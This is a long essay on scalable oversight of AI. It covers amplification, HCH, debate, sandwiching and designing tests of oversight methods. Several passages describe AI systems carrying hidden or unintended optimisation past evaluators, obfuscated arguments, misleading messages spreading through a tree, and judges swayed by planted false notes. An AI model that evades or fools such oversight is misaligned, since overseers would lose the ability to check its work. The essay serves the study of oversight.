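Random events are hard to check in parts, even for a perfect judge. Suppose a model has to simulate 100 tosses of a fair coin and reports 100 heads. Each toss looks plausible on its own, but anyone who counts the heads will know the report is fake, because the odds against it are about 10³⁰ to 1. A ridership forecast with a random element in each month could go wrong in the same way if every month were slightly too favorable. Irving and colleagues suggest that an honest debater could sometimes point to a total that exposes the problem, but they doubt that such a total always exists.

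### Decent people operating a machine they don't understand

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out his objections to the scheme at length in 2018, and Christiano replied between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky warned that his objections might rest on a misunderstanding. He recalled Christiano describing people who each live for one day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, while nobody has any idea of the overall picture.

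Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. The room as a whole gives sensible replies, but the man doesn't know what they mean. Yudkowsky pointed out that if one of the replies is a restaurant order, the man can't make it reflect his own taste in food.

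The same would be true of the man's morals. Yudkowsky imagined a crowd of good people who run a computer program by hand, each changing symbols according to a rule. Even if they are free to break the rule when their conscience objects, they can't know when to object if they don't understand the program, so their goodness has no effect on what it does.

Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, but said his argument had never assumed that they do. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because something in it is optimising, or searching hard, for an outcome that people did not intend. He wanted to start with weak agents that contained no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that made them more capable without introducing any, and repeat the process.

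Yudkowsky's crowd is a sound counterexample to the claim that any group of well-meaning agents is itself well-meaning. Christiano accepted that if aligned agents together carried out unaligned optimisation, "we're back to square one," but he needs only the narrower claim that some ways of combining agents add ability without adding harmful optimisation. It is harder to ensure that somebody can recognise those ways. If one evaluator asks what the user wants and another asks how best to achieve it, only someone who looks at both answers would notice that the group is now pursuing a crude guess at the user's wishes.

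In another discussion, a commenter pointed out that engineers sometimes build a comprehensible whole out of comprehensible parts. Chip factories have billions of components, and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code. These are good examples, but people judging a claim about 2036 can't test it the way programmers can run the kernel to see whether it crashes.

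A copy of a person must also keep that person's good intentions. Yudkowsky thought exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be a real advance, because an exact copy has no aims that the person lacks. Ordinary training can't rule out such extra aims, because it rewards only what evaluators can check. For example, a program that solves a Rubik's cube passes the test even if it also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. But he thought a system able to imitate people this precisely would have to be smarter than they are, so developers would already have built the dangerous system they were trying to make safe.

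Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He hoped that a smarter overseer with some insight into the model's reasoning could detect unwanted side effects, and that other techniques would limit how badly the model behaved in rare situations. He called both problems hard and said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed. Yudkowsky had understood one version of the scheme to need a million models checking each other. Christiano replied that this was only one option. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was out of the question and thought even a tenfold slowdown would be almost hopeless.

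### Inventing calculus-based methods in one-day shifts

Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name something that a system of this kind could never do. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks.

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error. The simplest methods look only at the slope of the error, which shows the direction in which it falls fastest. Training can take better steps if it also knows how the slope itself changes. The table of these changes is called the Hessian, and for a network with a million parameters it has a trillion entries. The Hessian-free method never writes out the table. To find how the slope changes in a direction v, it measures the slope at two nearby points and compares them:

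Hv ≈ (∇f(θ + εv) − ∇f(θ)) / ε

Here f is the error, ∇f is its slope, θ stands for the current parameters, H is the Hessian and ε is a small number. Two measurements give all the information needed about that direction.

Yudkowsky picked this method, which was already out of fashion, because he knew of no everyday comparison that would teach it. Thinking of a second derivative as acceleration isn't enough to design a training method. His agents are bright but live for only one day, in which they can get from arithmetic to algebra. If none of them ever understands calculus, he could not see how they would arrive at the method unless they were blindly running a larger program that did understand it. Their good intentions would then be as useless as those of the people changing symbols.

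Christiano replied that the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to run the experiment. He would not use this task, however, because he said inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can decompose thinking, and wanted to find simple tasks on which they expected different results.

In a separate exchange, Christiano explained his optimism by arguing that people can divide among themselves anything they can state formally. Different people could track different conditions that a theory must satisfy, so nobody would have to hold the whole theory in mind. An expert's intuition would reach the answer much faster, but the tree of people doesn't have to be fast, because the trained model takes its place.

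The other participant was thinking of problems where everything affects everything else. If each scientist had only a week to work and needed all of it to absorb what her predecessors had found, nobody would ever add anything. Giving everyone two weeks would help only until the field had produced two weeks' worth of reading. Christiano's proposal avoids this only if later workers can contribute without absorbing most of what came before, and he asked for examples of knowledge that people could not divide among themselves in this way.

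But working formally brings back the problem of intentions, because people who manipulate a theory without understanding it can't easily tell whether it merely makes good predictions or contains a process with its own aims. Christiano thought the group could also divide up the work of inspecting the theory for harmful plans. He expected this to be easier than discovering the theory, because the inspectors would only have to follow reasoning that the harmful process had been able to carry out.

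Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. Yudkowsky compared this to a Go program whose moves improve the longer it thinks, but only up to a point. Training new programs to imitate its longer deliberations would never get past that point. Christiano believed that people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each person had little time. Trials in which extra layers of people stopped helping well before the answers were good enough would be evidence against his view.

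Small trials may never settle this question. One defender of the approach accepted that it could work even if no small group with limited time ever solved the hardest exercise in a textbook its members hadn't read. A real tree would be vastly larger and could use additional tricks. This is a fair point, but it means we learn little from a failed trial, and defenders should be able to say how large a tree would have to fail before they changed their minds.

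### What companies can tell us

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, attacked the comparison with organisations in a post he described as intentionally uncharitable. He suspected that people who believed in dividing up problems had never worked at a company with more than a dozen employees. Most of the programmers' relays failed, as he would have predicted.

Wentworth's most persuasive examples involve only two people. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract, and her lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a better contract than the two of them can together. In his own experience, a product designer who can program does much better than a designer working with an engineer. People have long had strong financial reasons to close gaps like these, but they still have no general method for doing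 so.

Wentworth thinks the difficulty is a shortage of good interfaces, which are places to divide a problem so that the people on each side need to know little about the other. Assembly lines have good interfaces, but most new problems don't. An engineer in the comments wrote that in his own projects, the best way to fix a laser problem was sometimes to change the algorithm, and a chip problem might disappear when someone realised that the users needed something slightly different. Ten engineers could design a better device than any one of them, he wrote, but only because they kept explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlapped heavily. He thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have made no progress.

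Another commenter objected that groups achieve things individuals can't, and that start-up companies with more employees tend to sell for more. Wentworth answered that success leads to hiring, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He had never denied that some problems divide well, but a plan to make AI safe by dividing up every problem could fail if a single crucial part doesn't divide. This argument is strong against relying on the method for everything, but much weaker against using it for a task that people already know how to split.

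Wei Dai was also sceptical of HCH, but doubted that evidence from companies applied to it. Economists nearly always explain inefficiency in organisations by assuming that the members want different things. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiency disappears from their models, and it becomes hard to explain why large firms exist when everyone could work as a contractor. HCH is made up of copies of the same person, who share the same aims. It also has an unlimited supply of free labour, whereas companies have to economise on coordinators. Dai asked why these two advantages would still not be enough.

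Wentworth replied that most of his colleagues at start-ups of around 20 people had been on the same side but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He thought the main difficulty was often finding out who had contributed what, or how much something would burden someone else.

One participant gave the example of a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. This ended most of the negotiation, even though nobody had been trying to cheat. Dai accepted that honest people benefit from prices too, but pointed out that selfish people cause a further loss by misstating them. Free labour should also make the effort of working out costs less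 of a problem.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, added that a company must teach its procedures to every employee, while developers can work out a sophisticated procedure once and use it in every copy of a model. Wentworth found this convincing, but said that if the plan depended on it, testing it should be a high priority. Shah also argued that a hundred rounds with two subquestions each would approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which might have strategies that no human bureaucracy has. Wentworth was less impressed by this argument, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

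Dai's reply weakens the evidence from companies but gives no evidence that copies would do well. The relay does little to decide between the two sides, because Shah predicted before anyone played that one of the puzzles would be nearly impossible in ten-minute turns, and he remained hopeful about the general approach. The web-search trials are more informative and favour Wentworth. The copies all had the same goal and no careers to protect, yet they passed on the wrong question and failed to mention pages they couldn't open. But nobody had trained them together in a good procedure, so Shah's point is still open. If well-practised copies kept making such mistakes, the trouble would clearly lie in passing on information and not in conflicting aims.

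Wentworth also made an argument that would apply even to perfect colleagues: someone who can't tell real expertise from a convincing fake will also have trouble telling which adviser can, so asking more advisers doesn't solve the problem. One defender suggested that the person at the top could pass her question unchanged to something like a whole scientific community, whose teams would try different approaches, criticise one another, and spend over 99% of their effort on avoiding mistakes. Wentworth thought the wording of the question would already be a poor substitute for what she wanted to know. He said software developers often hear the full explanation and still build the wrong thing. And if the community overlooked something that she didn't know to look for, she wouldn't discover this by watching it work. He granted that the same is true of anyone's own reasoning.

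### Persuasive messages on their way up the tree

Wentworth also worried that false messages could spread through a tree even if everyone in it were honest. Someone far down might ignore the assigned question and instead report, with a stirring argument, that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Whoever reads this may feel obliged to pass it on. In an enormous tree, this would happen many times, and people would have to choose which messages to forward. The messages that reached the top would be the ones people most wanted to pass on, whether or not they were true.

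A simple model with invented figures shows when this would be a problem. Suppose everyone reads replies from b people, and each misleading reply has a probability s of taking over the reader's own answer. If a share q of the answers at one level are misleading, the share at the next level up is

1 − (1 − sq)ᵇ.

While q is small, this is roughly b × s × q. Misleading messages therefore multiply from level to level if b × s is greater than 1, and die out if it is less than 1, much as an infection does. If everyone reads ten replies, the dividing line is a 10% chance of being taken in. Here is what happens if one answer in a million at the bottom is misleading:

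| Levels above the bottom | Misleading answers if s = 5% | Misleading answers if s = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 64 million | 1.5% |
| 8 | 1 in 256 million | 32% |
| 10 | 1 in a billion | 99.5% |

The model assumes that each reader is fooled independently of the others, that misleading messages start only at the bottom, and that all such messages are equally persuasive. In reality their persuasiveness would vary, and the most persuasive would make up a larger share at each higher level, so the average chance of being fooled would understate the danger. Training never runs the whole tree, but each trained model learns from answers that rely on the previous model's answers. A message could therefore spread from round to round as it does from level to level.

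Researchers could plant false but stirring replies among honest ones and count how often people passed them on. If people passed on even the most successful ones less than one time in b, Wentworth's worry would matter little for that tree. Narrow questions should help, because someone who asked how many trains a timetable needs can ignore any reply that isn't a number. Experiments should help too, because a reader who can test a surprising claim doesn't have to rely on how convincing it sounds. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a group that could run them. He expected copies of himself to watch for such messages, but noted that most people probably believe the same about copies of themselves, and that most of them are probably wrong.

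### A textbook the model has never seen

The dispute continued into 2026, when Steven Byrnes dismissed iterated amplification as a dead end in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, citing both Yudkowsky and Wentworth. He expects systems built this way to affect the risk from superintelligence about as much as internet search engines do.

In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes also describes a thought experiment that resembles Yudkowsky's but would be easier to carry out. Developers would train a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed. They would then let the model read linear algebra textbooks while it worked, and give it problems that went beyond the textbooks. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

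Byrnes's reasoning depends on how language models work. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token it runs everything it has read so far through a fixed number of layers. Its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay the same throughout. Each concept in linear algebra makes sense only to someone who knows the ones before it. If this chain of concepts is too long for the model to work through in a single run, the textbook is incomprehensible at the start of every run, and so are any notes the model has written. A human student, however, changes as she reads. Byrnes says that if she could send her finished notes back in time to herself, they would hardly help, because her earlier self would still need weeks to learn what they meant.

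A commenter called Alex agreed that current models would fail but thought later ones might not. A model that had worked out what a matrix is could write an explanation suited to how it reads, and each later run could start from that explanation. Training could teach it to write such notes and to recognize when a note wasn't helping. Alex also doubted that automating AI research would require so many new concepts, given how much models have already learned.

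An agent who lives for one day is in much the same position as a model with fixed weights, since both can leave behind only notes. Byrnes's argument is therefore a serious one against HCH, but it has less force against iterated amplification, which changes the weights after every round. If a group of copies made even a little progress on the textbooks, distillation could build that progress into the next model, which would not have to relearn what a matrix is. When another commenter suggested a loop of this general kind, Byrnes replied that such a system might or might not be possible, and that his claim was only about imitation. The worst result for iterated amplification would be a first round in which the copies made no progress at all, because distillation would then have nothing to pass on.

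One reader of Byrnes's other post thought Yudkowsky's argument might prove too much. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, had probably just solved an open problem in mathematics, which seemed to conflict with the idea that such systems could never get very far. The reader added that the argument might still show that such systems could not become both superintelligent and aligned.

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Claude, is far stronger evidence of the same kind. It is almost certainly too long for a model to take in at once, so Claude probably worked on much of it from partial views. That counts against the idea that one mind has to hold all of such difficult work at once. But Claude already knew a lot of mathematics, whereas Yudkowsky's agents start with arithmetic. A computer also checked every step, so the proof is weak evidence about whether good intentions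 would survive in a field without such a checker.

Another recent discussion was about why AI companies had relied on reinforcement learning with checkable answers instead of amplifying their models' reasoning. One participant replied that the two have something in common, since much of the recent progress came from letting a model take a long time over a problem and then training it to solve the problem faster. The same participant argued that HCH is limited however people divide the work, because reasoning can't make up for missing evidence, and gathering the evidence often takes much less effort than working out what it would be. If no city like this one has let children travel free, the council would learn more about ridership from a six-month trial on the buses than from another layer of evaluators.

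## Deciding when to split, and testing whether it helped

Often the council has no time for a trial on the buses and has to judge the plan it already has. Splitting the plan is one way to judge it, but this suits some parts much better than others.

### What makes a task suitable

Splitting works best on tasks that consist mostly of self-contained questions whose answers people know how to combine. For example, the answer to "How many trains does the budget pay for?" is on one page, and people know to compare it with the number of trains in the timetable.

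The law already splits some tasks into parts. If someone sued over a debt never responds, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but the paperwork has to meet a fixed list of requirements, including that the company suing owns the debt. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that helped reviewers check such requirements one by one. Reviewers with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it, and 24% to 34% faster. Both groups worked through the same requirements, so the study shows that an assistant can help with a task that is already split, but not that splitting the task helped.

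Splitting is a poor choice for judging intent, or when the meaning runs through the whole text, as with the theme of a novel. Suppose the council suspects that its consultant slanted the plan to win the construction contract. Every figure might be defensible, and the slant might show only because all the doubtful ones lean the same way. Shared assumptions also count against splitting, for example if the ridership, fare and budget figures all depend on a housing estate that nobody has started building.

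Most real tasks include some work that can be split and some that one person should do whole. For the transit plan, the council could split the checks on trains and costs among several people, give all the ridership evidence to one person, and ask someone else to read everything and look for slant. A small pilot would help the council decide what to split. A few people could judge parts of old plans whose outcomes the council knows, while others judge the same plans whole. If people are wrong about the parts as often as they are about the whole, splitting hasn't made the plans easier to judge.

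### One evaluator with an AI assistant

The simplest alternative is to show the official the whole plan along with a model's objections or evidence. This takes one careful reading and a little computation. The main danger is that she will adopt the model's mistakes.

How much this happens depends on what the model shows her. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71% of the time and the AI 61%. Giving people only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the AI's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. The search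 results and quotations stopped helping once raters had enough practice, so a short trial could overstate the long-term benefit.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, from 416 raters and 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Some raters saw three candidate answers with reasons. Others saw the question split into subtasks, with the model's answers filled in where it was confident. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But on questions the model got wrong, where an overseer's job is to catch the error, human accuracy fell from about 36% to about 21% with either kind of help.

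Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of the conditions does not establish cause and effect. The subtask version was also a weak test of splitting, because the model filled in 96% of the subtasks on the largest set of questions and people mostly reviewed its work.

Xu and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Their trial of subtasks also included people who saw the model's two most likely answers to the whole question. These suggestions led to 47 correct answers on the same 122 questions, compared with 36 for subtasks. On the 17 deception questions, the suggestions led to 13 correct answers and subtasks to none. On the 20 questions about facts to look up, subtasks led to 11 correct answers and the suggestions to 6. These numbers are small, but they fit the criteria above.

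Models are suggestible too. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave model judges a false note about the case, attributed to an authority. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge would otherwise have got right, even though the judge had used its tools to gather decisive evidence. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Whichever method the council chooses should let evaluators see evidence and objections but hide other people's verdicts until they have given their own.

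### Debate before a judge

The judge of a debate reads the whole transcript, sometimes alongside the plan. A debate takes more computation than a single critique and gives the judge more to read. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This is a weak baseline, since few people would choose such an adviser.

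*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made the comparison fairer by letting the adviser argue for its own answer. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed with that answer and why. Weaker models judged answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

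Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one pair where debate didn't help, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from at least 67% without a critic to 31% or less with one, because the judge simply summarised the arguments it was given.

Later rounds of argument added almost nothing. In the successful pairs, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate at least 94% of the time. One independent critique is therefore the better first choice, though the critic should first be tested on a few cases with known answers to confirm that it outperforms the judge. But Elasky and colleagues tested only judging, and training models to debate might bring benefits that this experiment could not detect. A critic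 also would not help much against an obfuscated argument, because it might be unable to find the flaw.

### Specialists who each rule out one answer

Instead of splitting a question into parts, a council of experts could consider it together, with each expert judging only the possible answers in their own field. Suppose a metro line keeps running late, and a model has to say whether the main cause is the signals, the trains, the track or staffing. Nobody on the staff understands all four, but the signal engineer can still rule out the signals without knowing the actual cause.

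In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use answers like this to measure the model's accuracy. For each question, they pick one specialist at random, who sees the whole question and says whether the answer lies in his field. If he says no, they record whether the model avoided the option he ruled out.

A right answer always avoids it, while a wrong answer may do so by luck. With K options, a wrong answer avoids the rejected option with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), if every wrong option is equally likely to be the one rejected. So if the model avoids rejected options a share q of the time, its accuracy A is

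A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four possible causes and a model that avoids the rejected one 90% of the time, this gives 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Each "no" carries little information, so the method needs many of them. To match the precision of n fully correct answers, it needs

n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

rejections. In the metro example that is nearly four times as many. In one of the tests, a model had to sort financial reports into 16 industries and was right only about 20% of the time, which means about 71 rejections for every full answer. The method could still be cheap if no one can supply full answers at any price.

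No specialists took part in the experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from known answers, so we don't know how often a real engineer would wrongly clear his own department. The method also needs a list of possible answers, and a question like "Is this plan sound?" doesn't come with one. Finally, the method estimates a model's accuracy over many questions. For any one late line, four specialists might all say no, and the council would have ruled out more causes without finding the actual one.

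| Method | What an evaluator sees | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | One step and its evidence | Writing the tree, then many small judgements | Flaws that lie between the steps |
| One evaluator with an AI critic | The whole argument and the critic's objections | One careful reading | The evaluator copies the critic's mistakes, or can't read the whole argument |
| Debate | A transcript, sometimes with the argument | Several model runs and a longer reading | The critic is no better than the judge, or can't find the flaw |
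| Specialists | The whole question and one possible answer | Many answers from scarce experts | Open-ended questions, and causes that cross fields |

### Sandwiching

These methods are all meant for work that nobody can check, which makes them hard to test. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test them called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts use the oversight method to try to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the final result. The non-experts represent everyone in a future where models outperform every expert.

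*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes this as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep working until they are convinced that the model is doing well. In the outer loop, the experts judge whether the non-experts were right, and the researchers improve the method and try again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, because no one could run the outer loop for a system beyond human experts.

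The paper's own trial was simpler and used an answer key instead of experts. People answered exam questions, or questions about stories they had no time to finish, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. People with the assistant beat the model alone by about 10 points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. They still sometimes accepted false statements and were very confident in them.

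The results exclude one of the five participants on each task, who did better unaided than the model. Excluding them makes sense because such a person isn't a non-expert, but a new trial should screen participants before it begins.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied sandwiching to a form of splitting in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. Their system helps someone specify a website by asking a tree of small multiple-choice questions, in which earlier answers shape later ones. With GPT-5, the resulting document met 67% of the user's requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were closer, at 62% and 57%. But the tests simulated users with a model that had the full list of requirements, whereas real people often don't know what they want from a website until they see one they dislike. Another model marked the results.

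### Finding test cases with known answers

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute propose two kinds of test task. The first kind is easy for experts to judge but hard for other people, as in sandwiching. For example, a transport economist could settle in an hour whether a forecast is credible, and the test would measure how close non-experts get to the economist's judgment with each method.

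The second kind is finished research published after the model's training data ends. The researchers know how the project turned out, but the model can't have memorised it. Non-experts would try to reach the right conclusion with the model's help. This is closer to the research that developers hope to automate. The model must not be able to look up the result online. Published results may also turn out to be wrong, so the best cases are ones that other groups have since confirmed. Using older models would give researchers more cases to choose from, but those models would be less helpful.

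A first attempt can use existing materials. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts either confirmed each solution or marked what was wrong with it.

### A test for one task

Suppose the council expects to judge many transit plans and wants to know whether splitting is worth the trouble. It could have several experts read each old plan in full, without hurrying, to produce a reference verdict. Plans on which these experts disagree should go into a separate group, because uncertainty about the correct answers made Ought's results hard to interpret.

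Three separate groups would then judge the same plans. The first would see only the root claim. If they do well, the wording of the claims is revealing whether they are true. The second would use the split method. In the third, one evaluator would read the whole plan, with as much time as the split method took in total. That total should include preparation, or the third group will be too weak a comparison. Six steps with five evaluators each, at four minutes a judgement, take two hours. If an expert also spent three hours writing the tree and another spent an hour on rebuttals, the single evaluator should get six hours.

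She might not use them well. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in time didn't consistently improve accuracy, so it would be worth adding a group in which three people each read the plan for two hours and then vote. The comparison should also include the model's own verdict, because a method that is no more accurate than accepting that verdict isn't adding oversight. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) argues, it is hard to give useful help to judges who already have answers from an AI that is usually right.

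Half of the plans should contain a planted flaw, and each should have a sound twin that is otherwise identical. No evaluator should see both. The flaws need to be of different kinds, because splitting should catch some much more easily than others:

| Planted flaw | Example | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| False figure | The plan gives 20 million bus passengers and its source gives 16 million | The evaluator of that step |
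| Missing context | The plan doesn't mention the reopened bus routes | Someone who knows the city's bus history |
| Missing step | The tree leaves out running costs | The evaluator of the root claim |
| Facts that interact | The reopened routes are the ones with distant stops | Someone who sees both parts of the tree |
| Shared assumption | Ridership and fares both depend on an unbuilt housing estate | Someone who compares the steps |
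| Slant | Every doubtful figure favours the new line | Someone who reads everything |

People who plant flaws tend to plant the ones they can imagine. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team tries to find them. The council could do the same with its plans.

Evaluators should also have to say what is wrong with an argument. Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies of oversight record only whether the verdict was right. Someone who rejects a bad plan because she distrusts consultants would count as correct in such a study, but she can't reliably judge other plans that way.

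The council should fix the settings, including the depth of the trees, the number of evaluators, and the rule for combining their answers, before anyone sees the results. Ought chose its settings afterwards, which made its best results hard to trust. The council can try as many settings as it likes on one set of plans, provided it tests the best ones on another set.

The second set has to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% accuracy, the council would need about 290 plans for each method. If both methods judge the same plans, and exactly one method is right on about a fifth of them, about 155 plans are enough. The council should keep separate counts of flawed plans that pass and sound plans that fail, because accepting a bad plan usually harms a city more than rejecting a good one, and in training it rewards the model for bad work.

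The main reason to split an argument is that sometimes nobody can read all of it, but a fair comparison with a single evaluator requires an argument that somebody can read whole. The test should therefore include plans of 20, 100 and 500 pages, with the single evaluator's time growing at the same rate as the split method's. If splitting does worse on the short plans but the gap narrows as plans get longer, that is some reason to use it on plans too long for anyone to read. If the gap stays the same or widens, the council would do better to ask for shorter plans.
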